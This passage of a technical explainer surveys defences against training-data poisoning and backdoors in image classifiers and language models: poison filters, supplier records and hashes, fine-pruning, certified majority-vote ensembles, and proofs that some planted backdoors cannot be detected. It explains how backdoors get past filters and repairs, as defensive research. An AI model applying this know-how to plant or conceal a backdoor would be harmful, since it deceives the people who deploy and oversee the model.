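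SCR's lowest detection rate on CIFAR-10 was 98.2%, against a simple patch when 1% of the training images were poisoned. It missed 9 of the 500 poisoned images. That is probably too few to plant a backdoor triggered by a sticker on a real sign, since the most similar pattern in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's tests needed 128 poisoned images.

The published tests of SCR cover only attacks aimed at a single class, and the step that singles out a class depends on there being only one target. Without that step, SCR wrongly flagged between 47% and 63% of clean images. An attacker who poisoned several classes might make a strong common shift look normal, and Yang and colleagues leave this case to future work.

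*SAGE* needs the smallest checked set of all, but two of the examples in it must be confirmed poison. The other 20 are clean, two from each class. The researchers first train a network on a separate dataset to place similar pictures close together. The filter then gives each suspect image a score between 0 and 1:

score(x) = Σⱼ exp(τ × similarity(x, j)) × gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ × similarity(x, j))

The sums run over the 22 checked images. The value of gⱼ is 1 if checked image j is poisoned and 0 if clean, and τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. The score is the poisoned share of the checked images, with similar ones counting for more. The filter discards anything that scores 0.5 or above.

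SAGE found on average between 480 and 500 of the 500 poisoned images in three attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen picture without a trigger. It also discarded between 272 and 506 clean images, or 0.6% to 1.0% of the clean data. The paper's "false positives" figure of 35.4% to 50.8% is the share of discarded images that were clean. When the researchers chose the clean examples at random instead of taking two per class, SAGE discarded 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

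SAGE did worse against backdoors. The four tested backdoors succeeded about 90% of the time before filtering, and between 13% and 46% after filtering and retraining. On a harder dataset, the filter found only 126 of 250 poisoned images in an attack without a trigger.

| Filter | What it assumes about the poison | Checked images | Poison found | Clean data flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | It lies far out in the direction of greatest variation | None | 77% to 100% of images | At least 14%, if the trainer allows for 500 |
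| Activation clustering | It forms a separate group within its class | None | Nearly 100% of images | Almost none |
| SCAn | It gives one class two identities | 1,000 | 95% of classes | 0% to 0.15% of classes |
| SCR | It shifts the features of one class in a common direction | 300 | 99.7% of images | 2.0% of images |
| SAGE | It resembles poison that somebody has already confirmed | 22, including 2 poisoned | 96% to 100% of images, for attacks without a trigger | 0.6% to 1.0% of images |

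The rows can't be used to rank the filters, because they come from different attacks and datasets and each team was testing its own method. The firm already has enough checked images to use SCR or SCAn. To use SAGE, somebody would first have to find two poisoned images. If 1% of the images are poisoned, a reviewer would have to sample 473 at random for a 95% chance of including at least two, and would still have to recognise both. SAGE is therefore more useful after an incident has exposed some of the poisoned images than as a first check.

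### Whether a filter can tell poison from an ordinary pattern

Every filter in the table relies on an assumption about what poison looks like. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that this is unavoidable because, without some assumption about the data or the attack, a planted trigger cannot be distinguished from any other feature that a network learns.

In their main example, they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the label "cat" unchanged. A network trained on these pictures became more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Each poisoned picture is correctly labeled and looks like a plausible photograph of a cat in a hat.

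A second training set could contain exactly the same pictures and labels without having been attacked, because the cats' owners really did put hats on them. A filter that examines only pictures and labels must return the same result for both sets, so it will either wrongly discard the pictures of cats in hats from the clean set or wrongly keep them in the poisoned one.

Models can respond to triggers that no attacker planted. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which antlers made CIFAR-10 models classify images as "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on natural triggers like these. The score meant to reveal poisoned groups did not distinguish sets of images containing the triggers from entirely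 clean sets, and many of the clean sets looked more suspicious.

Khaddaj and colleagues do not conclude that filtering is hopeless, only that a filter should state its assumption openly. They choose to assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. To define strength, they let g(k) be the network's average output on examples with a certain feature when exactly k training examples have it. A higher output means more confidence in the example's training label. The strength is the effect of adding one more such example:

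s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A successful backdoor must be strong at some point. The trigger does nothing when the training set has no poisoned examples and works when it has all of them, so g starts low, ends high, and must rise steeply somewhere in between. If another feature in the data were stronger still, it would make an even better trigger, and there would be no reason for a filter to single out the planted one.

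To measure strength without knowing the trigger, the researchers trained 100,000 networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 and estimated how much including each training image affects a network's output on every other image. They then searched for groups of images that most strongly support one another, and discarded the 10% of the data that appeared most often in those groups.

The next table shows the accuracy on images with the trigger for four of the eight test cases. A high number means the trigger no longer works. ISPL is an earlier filter based on the assumption that training on poisoned examples does not help the network classify clean ones.

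| Attack and poison rate | No filter | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| False labels, 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Correct labels, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Correct labels, simpler attack, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

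The new filter was the only one in the comparison to restore accuracy to at least 83% in all eight cases. But ISPL did slightly better in six of the eight and failed badly only on the last attack in the table. Activation clustering and spectral signatures did much worse here than in their original papers. Khaddaj and colleagues wrote their own version of the spectral method, which could explain some of the difference.

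The strongest-feature filter also discards at least 4,250 clean images when it removes 10% of the data at a poison rate of 1.5%, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. The 100,000 training runs are a bigger obstacle. At eight minutes each, the low end of what Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov needed for a CIFAR-10 model, they would occupy one graphics card for about a year and a half.

The assumption failed in one of the eight cases. With 2,500 poisoned images, a random half of the data already contained far more of them than the network needed, so adding another made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Using smaller subsets, with 30% of the data, solved the problem. But the researchers noticed the problem because they knew which images they had poisoned, and a contractor would not know that it had chosen the wrong subset size.

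The distinction between planted and natural triggers may matter less to the sign firm than it does in theory. A sticker that makes the classifier mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs is dangerous whether the supplier planted it or it was on real signs by coincidence, so the firm would want to know about both kinds. The distinction does matter when the firm decides whether to keep buying from the supplier, and when the contractor decides what to discard, since deleting every strong feature would also delete features the classifier needs.

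### What the pictures leave out

The argument about cats in hats applies to a filter that checks only pictures and labels. A contractor usually also knows who supplied each picture and when, which can distinguish two sets of identical pictures. If the cats in hats came from hundreds of unconnected photographers, that suggests a fashion, but 500 of them in one supplier's delivery suggest that the supplier included them deliberately.

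Source records also make an imprecise filter more useful. Suppose the firm's 50,000 images came from 20 suppliers, with 2,500 each, and the contractor runs a filter with SCR's average rates. It flags about 1,470 images, of which only a third are poisoned. Sorting them by supplier gives a much clearer picture:

| | Flagged images from the hostile supplier | Flagged images from each other supplier |
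|---|---|---|
| All 500 poisoned images come from one supplier | About 538 | About 49 |
| The attacker sells through all 20 names, with 25 poisoned images under each | About 73 | About 73 |

In the first row, the contractor can discard everything from one supplier and lose 2,000 clean images, or 4% of the clean data. This also removes any of that supplier's poisoned images that the filter missed. In the second row, the records are accurate but don't help.

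Source records replace an assumption about the pictures with one about who supplied them. The new assumption is that the attacker controls few sources and that innocent patterns are spread over many, so the records do not refute Khaddaj and colleagues. Tang and colleagues similarly describe an attacker who has complete control of some data sources and none of the rest. An attacker who supplies data under enough names can make planted and natural patterns look alike in the records too. Innocent suppliers can also look guilty. One that works in a single city may photograph the same local sticker hundreds of times, and another may print its logo on every picture.

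A more direct test is to leave out one supplier's data at a time, retrain, and see what changes. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues explain why Baracaldo and colleagues' earlier defence, which is based on data provenance, does not work against backdoors. The defence judges data by their effect on the model's performance, but the trainer has no examples containing the trigger, so the harm would not show up. It also needs too many training runs for large networks.

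The test becomes useful once somebody has a candidate trigger. If the firm had found a coloured square by searching the weights, the contractor could train 20 models, each without a different supplier's data, and test them on clean signs with the square added. The square should fail to trigger the backdoor in the model trained without the hostile supplier's data.

### Hashes and snapshots

Source records are of little use if the files have since changed. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one pixel gives a different code. If the contractor records a hash for each image on delivery and computes it again before training, it can detect any file altered or replaced in between. The checksums that Carlini and colleagues proposed for web datasets work the same way.

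A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded. The hostile supplier's 500 images would pass every time, because they were poisoned before anyone recorded a hash. Hashes can also raise false alarms. When a website resizes or recompresses its pictures, their hashes change even though the pictures still show the same things, so a trainer who rejects every mismatch will lose some harmless images.

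A snapshot is a fixed copy of a whole dataset from a known date. It lets the contractor run a new filter on exactly the data that went into the model, even years later, and find every image from a supplier who later comes under suspicion. Without one, a trainer who collected pages from the web may be unable to check them again, because the pages may have changed or disappeared.

A snapshot keeps any poisoned text that was online when it was taken, including false Wikipedia edits timed to be captured. The trainer could compare it with a later snapshot and leave out text that volunteers have since deleted. This works only if somebody noticed the edit. Poisoned comments on an abandoned blog may stay in every later snapshot because nobody maintains the page.

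The firm can reasonably ask its contractor for the number of images from each supplier in each class, the delivery dates, the hashes and a stored copy of the training set. It would need separate proof that the contractor trained the delivered model on that copy and nothing else. The records also depend on what suppliers say about themselves. A supplier who resells images bought from strangers appears as a single source, so the contractor would have to ask that supplier where the images came from.

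## Limiting the effect of poison that was not found

Filters and source records can reduce the amount of poison in a training set, but they cannot show that none is left. The firm can still try to weaken any backdoor by altering the finished classifier, which requires only the weights and some clean images. The contractor can, at greater expense, train a new model in a way that stops a limited number of poisoned images from changing its answers.

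### Pruning and retraining the finished network

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which here means training the delivered network a little longer on clean images. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) explain in *Fine-Pruning* why this often leaves a backdoor in place. A network is made of units called neurons, each of which outputs a number, and in the networks they studied a neuron that outputs zero is dormant. Some neurons were dormant on clean inputs and became active when the trigger appeared. Fine-tuning changes only weights that affect the loss on the clean examples. Dormant neurons don't affect that loss, so fine-tuning doesn't change their weights.

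Fine-pruning removes these neurons before the extra training:

1. Run the network on clean inputs and record the average output of each neuron in a late layer.
2. Remove the neurons one at a time, starting with the least active.
3. Stop when accuracy on the clean inputs falls below a chosen limit.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean inputs to recover the lost accuracy.

Removing the first neurons made no difference because nothing activated them. The backdoors stopped working reliably after Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons, when clean accuracy was still close to its original level. Removing more neurons reduced the network's performance on clean inputs.

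| Network | Measure | No repair | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Clean accuracy | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| | Attack success rate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | Clean accuracy | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| | Attack success rate | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | Clean accuracy | 84.9% | 85.7% | 87.3% |
| | Attack success rate | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

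The traffic-sign attack was an especially hard test because the training set contained a poisoned copy of every image and any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker.

An attacker who controls training can prepare for pruning by making the same neurons handle both the backdoor and the model's normal task, so that pruning removes only decoy neurons. Fine-pruning still reduced this attack's success rate to 0% on face and speech recognition and 36.6% on traffic sign recognition, because clean inputs activate the shared neurons and fine-tuning can change them. A data supplier cannot carry out this attack because it requires removing neurons from the model and putting them back. However, training that the attacker does not control might still store a trigger in neurons that the model also uses for its normal task.

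These experiments covered one family of image and speech networks. In language models, extra clean training slowly weakened Souly and colleagues' backdoors, but Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor survived three rounds of it.

### Why the firm cannot confirm the repair

Without the trigger, the firm can measure only the repaired network's clean accuracy, which can rise even if the backdoor still works. In the traffic-sign results, fine-tuning alone raised clean accuracy by 0.8 points but left a backdoor that worked 92.1% of the time.

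For the same reason, the firm would not know when to stop pruning. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg stopped after clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%. Before any fine-tuning, this reduced the attack's success rate to 0% on faces and 13% on speech, but left it at 35% on traffic signs. A four-point fall would take the firm's classifier from 96.2% to 92.2%, so fine-tuning would have to recover 2.8 points for it to pass again.

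The firm also has to keep the images it uses for the repair out of the new acceptance test. If it splits its 1,000 images equally between the two, the confidence interval for the new score will be about 40% wider than before.

The firm could check the repair indirectly with a harmless backdoor like Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's. The contractor would plant a known pattern in a copy of the model, and the firm would repair the copy and test whether the pattern still worked. If it did, the firm would have good reason to distrust the repair. Even if the repair disabled the pattern, the supplier's sticker might still work, because the network may have learned the sticker differently.

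Adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning should make a repair more thorough. Enough noise would erase the backdoor and everything else the network learned, which is equivalent to starting again from random weights. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg do not know how much noise is enough, and the firm's 1,000 images are too few to retrain a network that was originally trained on 50,000.

### Training on poisoned data with a few clean examples

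A contractor who still has the training set can try to keep the network from learning the backdoor. Alex and colleagues do this with 250 clean images, and they test their method against several attacks at once. They train a network for 30 passes through the data and record the loss on every image after each pass. Some triggers are easier to learn than ordinary features and others are harder, so they look for any unusual sequence of losses. They compare each image's losses with those of the 50 clean images most similar by that measure, discard the 40% of images that differ most, and train a new network on the rest.

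With the method, seven attacks on CIFAR-10 that together poisoned about 8% of the data had an average success rate of 7.98%, and six attacks on German traffic signs averaged 10.29%. With the other defences tested, the averages were 64.48% and 84.28%, respectively. One attack on each dataset still worked noticeably better than the others, so the low averages do not mean that the method stopped every attack.

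The attacks also affected one another. A single-pixel trigger failed on traffic signs when used alone but succeeded more than 90% of the time when the other attacks were present. A contractor who tests one kind of poison at a time could therefore underestimate the danger from several hostile suppliers.

The method discards 40% of the data no matter how little of it is poisoned. The contractor would lose 20,000 of its 50,000 images, at least 19,500 of them clean. Alex and colleagues report only a small loss of accuracy, but the firm's classifier has just 1.2 points to spare.

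Guo and colleagues, who use 10 clean images per class, found that when a backdoor is strong, poisoned images usually stand apart from clean ones in the network's features, but the network learns them early and soon predicts their false labels. When a backdoor is weak, such as one hidden among Tang and colleagues' cover images, the poisoned images blend in, but the network learns the real categories first, and for a while its predictions differ from the false labels.

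Their method therefore trains only on images whose label matches the class of clean images they most resemble. It also gives a negative weight to images that lie far from the clean ones, so that training pushes the network away from their labels. Against three benchmark attacks, accuracy stayed above 90% and attack success below 10%, while every rival defence let at least one attack succeed more than 60% of the time. Training took about 15% longer than usual.

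*Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2023) describes a method that needs no clean images but is meant for a trainer who already knows that the data contain poison. It first treats the 1% of images with the lowest loss as poisoned and the 20% with the highest loss as clean. It then finds the features that best separate the two groups and uses them to sort the whole dataset, repeating this step eight times. On CIFAR-10 it found 99.95% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged 0.06% of the clean ones, which would be about 30 of the firm's images. Most of the attacks poisoned 5% of the data, five times the rate in the firm's case. The sorting step always produces a "poisoned" group, so the method is less suitable for detecting whether an attack took place.

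### A limit on average error

All these results come from particular attacks, and an attacker may invent a new one. A certificate is a proven limit on the poison's effect that holds for every attack within a stated budget.

An early form, from Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, limits a model's average loss. Their trainer removes outliers, meaning examples far from the others in their class, and then trains a simple classifier on the rest. If there are n clean examples, the argument runs:

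average loss on new inputs ≈ (loss on the clean training data) / n ≤ (loss on the clean and poisoned training data) / n

The second step holds because a loss is never negative, so adding the poisoned examples cannot make the total smaller. The researchers then calculate the highest value the right-hand side could reach if the attacker chose the worst examples that the outlier filter would accept. The limit is approximate because they assume that the training set is large enough to represent new inputs and that removing outliers from the clean data hardly changes the model.

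A classifier that distinguishes the digit 1 from the digit 7 had a certified maximum error rate of 7%, even when an attacker added poison equal to 30% of the clean data. But this limit assumed a filter that used the true centre of each class, which no real trainer knows. When the filter estimated the centres from the poisoned data instead, an attack with the same amount of poison raised the error to 40%.

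This kind of certificate would not help the firm much with a hidden trigger because, like the acceptance test, it covers only ordinary inputs.

### Certifying one answer by majority vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) certifies individual answers instead. The trainer divides the data into k separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes the models' most common answer. The trainer assigns each example to a part using a simple hash of that example alone, so adding one example cannot move any of the others. For images, the hash is the remainder when the sum of the pixel values is divided by k.

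An added image can therefore affect only one model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the winning label to the runner-up, which reduces the gap between them by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer is certain to survive this many added images:

certified insertions = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. The value of t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

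Suppose the contractor trains 100 models, each on about 500 of the firm's images. For one photograph, 78 models vote "stop", 12 vote "speed limit", and the other 10 are spread over the remaining signs. The gap is 66 votes, so the answer would stay the same if an attacker added up to 33 images, or 32 if "speed limit" wins ties. Replacing an existing image counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so the answer is guaranteed to stay the same for only up to 16 replacements.

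The formula also works if the training set already contains poison. If the attacker added no more than 33 images, the certificate proves that the ensemble (the group of models that vote) gives the same answer as it would have given without them, but it does not prove that the answer is correct.

Partition certificates can also cover backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must fail on models trained without the poison. The system must also count the votes on each input as it arrives, because a large majority on a photograph of a clean stop sign does not certify the answer for the same sign with a trigger sticker on it.

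The hostile supplier's 500 images are far more than the 33 in this example. They would average five per model, which might be enough to give all 100 models the backdoor. On a stop sign with the sticker, the vote for "speed limit" could then be 100 to 0. The certificate would be correct that the answer could survive 50 changes to the training data, but the attacker made 500. A unanimous vote is reassuring only if the firm has good reason to think the attacker made fewer changes than the certified number.

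The gap cannot exceed k, so, ties aside, the contractor would need more than 1,000 models to cover 500 added images. Each model would train on fewer than 50 images, or about five per sign, and nearly all the models would have to agree.

### The cost in accuracy

Models trained on so few images make many mistakes, although voting cancels some out. The last column below gives the number of additions or removals at which half the test images are still both correctly labelled and certified.

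| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes covered for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
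| | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

A network can learn digits from a few dozen images. CIFAR-10 is much harder, and with 1,000 parts the ensemble labels fewer than half the test images correctly. Newer networks would probably do better than those tested, but none of the results for photographs or traffic signs comes close to the firm's 95% target while covering 500 poisoned images.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger certificates by using each example in several models, arranged in a set pattern. Such improvements may have a limit. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate answers require n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If this is right, partition methods that use the most data-efficient learner are already within a constant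 factor of the best possible defence. Ignoring that factor, the contractor could tolerate 500 poisoned images among 50,000 only if it could train a network to recognise all ten signs from about 100 images.

The contractor could get more useful protection by dividing the images by supplier instead of by pixel values. With 20 suppliers and one model for each, a hostile supplier would control one vote however many images it poisoned, so it could not change a result decided by three votes or more. Levine and Feizi did not test this arrangement, and each model would have to learn from about 2,500 images that might all come from the same city. An attacker who sold under several names would control several votes.

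### Certificates for narrower attacks

Stronger certificates are possible if the attacker can change only the labels, because all the models can then share features learned from the unlabelled images. When Levine and Feizi used this approach on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, the vote was 89.0% accurate, and for half the test images, changing 392 labels could not have changed its result. The method would suit a contractor that took its own photographs and paid outsiders to label them, but the firm's hostile supplier also provides the images.

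Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, question whether so many parts are necessary. The usual calculation assumes that one false label can change a model's vote. They calculate how many it would take for each model, then find the fewest labels an attacker would have to change to overturn the majority. On CIFAR-10, 10 parts withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels under their calculation than 1,000 parts did under the usual one. The exact calculation applies to infinitely wide networks, a mathematical idealisation that makes the effect of each label easier to calculate, so the contractor could not apply this result directly to an ordinary classifier.

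*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) addresses an attacker who alters both the training data and the later input, as in a backdoor attack. The trainer repeatedly draws a random sample of the data, adds random noise to it and trains a model on it, then averages the models' answers. The noise hides small alterations, so the trainer can prove that they cannot change the result. The user can set separate limits on the number of altered examples, the size of each alteration and the change to the input. The framework does not cover an attacker who inserts new examples.

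Other certificates follow a single training run and calculate how far poison could have moved the weights. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) takes this approach, which could be combined with partitioning. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, the limits from one existing method of this type become too loose to be useful after only a few training steps, especially with more than two classes.

### Certificates for language models

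Majority voting is harder to apply to language models because each token affects the ones that follow. If poison changes the first token of a reply, a certificate for the second token no longer applies. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have all the models vote on each token before any of them generates the next, or vote on short phrases as a whole.

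They also certify two different properties. "Stability" means that the poison cannot change the reply at all, while "validity" means that it cannot produce a particular harmful reply. Validity is often what the user cares about, since many differently worded replies are equally safe.

In their largest experiment, they divided 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have needed to change at least 249 examples to make the ensemble choose a different tool. This is almost the maximum possible with 500 models and well above the 50 to 90 poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a simple backdoor in an ordinary fine-tuned model, although the tasks and models differed.

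The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. Only 100 training examples per part were probably enough because the original model already had general language ability. Running all 500 models one after another on a single graphics card took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original. Running the models in parallel on more hardware could shorten the wait but would not reduce the total computation.

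Certificates were much weaker for preference data, which the researchers divided into only 20 parts. With nine changed examples, the basic method certified that the first token would stay the same for 10–46% of prompts, depending on the model. A more elaborate voting rule raised this to 42–62%.

Voting sometimes protected models against much more poison than the certified amount. One attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against the ensemble. This result does not guarantee similar protection against other attacks.

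These certificates cover only the data used after pretraining. All the models in an ensemble start from the same pretrained weights, so a backdoor in those weights could affect every vote.

### What the firm would need to check a certificate

A certificate depends on how the contractor trained the models, so the firm cannot verify it from the weights alone. The firm would also need the vote counts for each answer, the rule that assigned images to parts, the training data and the settings for every model. Levine and Feizi's procedure sorts the images before training and fixes the random seed, so it should produce exactly the same weights each time on the same software and hardware. The firm could then retrain the models and compare them with the ones it received. Training on a part of 1,000 images takes about 1.5 minutes, so training on 100 smaller parts should take no more than two and a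 half hours on similar equipment.

The firm would also have to look for anything the models share. Levine and Feizi found that some existing code adjusted the brightness of images using averages from the whole training set, even though each model trained on only a small part of it. A poisoned image could then affect every model slightly, and the proof would no longer hold. They corrected the code to calculate the averages separately for each part. A shared starting model causes the same problem if its training data included the suspect images.

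The contractor trained the firm's current classifier on all 50,000 images together, so there are no separate votes to count. To get a partition certificate, the firm would have to order a new set of models and probably accept a lower accuracy target.

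## Knowing what can be proved about hidden backdoors

The searches, filters and repairs described so far each rely on some sign that a backdoor tends to leave, such as a small trigger or an unusual group of training images. Cryptographers have proved that no practical test can catch every backdoor planted by certain attackers who train the model themselves or edit its weights. The firm can therefore learn little from these proofs about a supplier who only sold it images.

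### What "undetectable" means

Many papers call a backdoor stealthy because it got past a handful of known detectors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave a stricter definition that also covers detectors nobody has invented yet. They compare two ways of producing a model. An honest trainer runs an agreed procedure. The attacker runs a different one, which returns a model and a secret key, and anyone with the key can make a small change to an input that switches the model's answer. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector treats the two kinds of model almost identically:

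|P(flags an honest model) − P(flags a backdoored model)| ≤ a negligible amount

"Efficient" means the detector's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Negligible" means the gap shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. An efficient detector that flags 5% of honest models would therefore flag about 5% of backdoored ones too, so its verdict would not help tell them apart.

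The definition has one version for detectors with query access and a stricter one for detectors with white-box access. The sign firm has white-box access. Under either version, an undetectable backdoor can't noticeably lower clean accuracy, because the acceptance test would then work as a detector.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can add a backdoor to any model, whatever procedure trained it, that is undetectable to someone who can only query the model. They assume only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Even a user who has the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. The weights may still reveal that a backdoor is there, because the construction hides the triggers but not the part of the model that checks for them.

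Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and does not change under further gradient-based training.

Their white-box theorem covers much simpler models. The main one is a network with a single hidden layer, in which the trainer draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. The attacker uses the agreed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random draw. No efficient detector can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even if it has the weights, the training data and the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Cryptographers rely on similar assumptions for codes meant to withstand quantum computers.

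Trainers usually adjust every layer of a network, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box backdoor in the starting weights could survive such training.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result to models trained by any procedure, provided that even honest companies obfuscate their models before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing its behavior. The proof needs a strong form of obfuscation that is far from practical, and the sign firm's contractor delivers ordinary, unobfuscated weights.

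Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a guarantee that holds even against a detector with unlimited computing power. It covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix, which compresses n numbers into m and stays fixed during training.
- The other layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs by too much.
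- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, like the pixel values of a picture.

The attacker changes only how the first layer's random numbers are generated. If that layer compresses n numbers into m, the largest possible gap between how often a detector flags backdoored models and how often it flags honest ones is then on the order of √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, even the best possible detector would flag backdoored models only about ten percentage points more often.

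Unlike the sticker on the stop sign, this backdoor lets its owner find two very different inputs that produce almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can do this efficiently. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the main white-box backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues lacks such a guarantee, and that people without the key can efficiently do better than its owner.

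In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove the theorem closest to everyday practice. Their attacker takes a trained image classifier and edits the weights of its last layers. The theorem shows that no efficient detector can reliably distinguish the edited model from a clean reference model, assuming that a certain kind of faint pattern is hard to find in random data.

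The clean reference is the original classifier with random noise added to some of its weights. Choudhary and colleagues consider this fair because the noise hardly ever changes the classifier's answers, so a sound detector should pass it. A user who ordered an honestly trained model could object that honest training doesn't end with adding noise to the weights. The theorem does not rule out a detector that recognises the noise and flags both the backdoored model and the clean reference, and the user would be right to treat such a flag as evidence of tampering.

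The detector's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, but it may do so quite slowly, so the guarantee is also weaker than Goldwasser and colleagues'.

In tests on German traffic signs, the attack lowered a vision transformer's accuracy from 98.0% to 97.6%, which would still meet the firm's 95% target, and it worked on 70.8% of triggered images. It lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, another common network, from 94.4% to 87.4%. Choudhary and colleagues also ran three existing detectors, including Wang and colleagues' search for small patterns. Across all their datasets, the detectors flagged backdoored and reference models at rates that differed by an average of only 12 percentage points.

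| Result | What the attacker controls | Models covered | What the detector has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, query access | The finished model | Any | The model's answers |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box access | The random numbers used in training | Some networks with one hidden layer | Weights, training data and random numbers |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | The model before release | Networks that honest trainers would obfuscate | Weights |
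| Bogdanov and colleagues | The random numbers for the first layer | Deep networks that meet three conditions | Weights and unlimited computing power |
| Choudhary and colleagues | The finished weights | Ordinary image classifiers | Weights |

No row covers a data supplier. Goldwasser and colleagues think an attacker is unlikely to achieve white-box undetectability through poisoned data, because of spectral filters like Tran and colleagues', but they do not prove this. Such a filter also needs the training data, which the firm does not have.

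### When the trigger reaches the model only through labels

A supplier might try to gain some of the same advantage by basing the trigger on a secret. The trigger could be any sticker whose pattern satisfies a secret formula, rather than one particular sticker. If the firm blocked every sticker it had seen, the supplier could print new ones. The firm would have to work out the formula to block those too, so the supplier would want one that is impossible to work out from examples.

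The preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this plan fails when the formula affects training only through labels. Kaneko treats the trigger as a rule, V, for classifying inputs, where V(x) is 1 if x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. A successful backdoor must go off on nearly all triggered inputs and almost no others. Let ε₁ be the share of triggered inputs on which it fails to go off, and ε₀ the share of other inputs on which it goes off by mistake. There must also be a test, B, that can tell from the model's output whether the backdoor has gone off.

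The trainer receives a sample S of inputs with labels that depend on V. Nothing else in the training, including the architecture, settings and random numbers, may depend on V. The inputs in S must come from the same distribution as those on which the attacker later uses the backdoor.

Under these conditions, installing the trigger rule is the same thing as learning it. Kaneko's lemma turns the training procedure into a classifier for triggers:

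h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

To classify an input x, h trains a model on S, shows it x and checks whether the backdoor goes off. The proof is short:

1. Training and checking are both efficient, so h is efficient.
2. Only S depends on V, so h has learned V from labelled examples and nothing else.
3. h is wrong exactly when the backdoor fails or goes off by mistake, so it has the same error rates.

The overall error is therefore at most

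ε₁ × P(V = 1) + ε₀ × P(V = 0)

Suppose a tenth of the inputs contain the trigger, and the backdoor fails on 10% of those and activates on 1% of the rest. Then h is wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9, or 1.9%, of inputs.

If an efficient algorithm can learn the rule, a user with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun the training and obtain a copy of it. Otherwise, training on the poisoned data can't teach the model the rule either, so there is no working backdoor.

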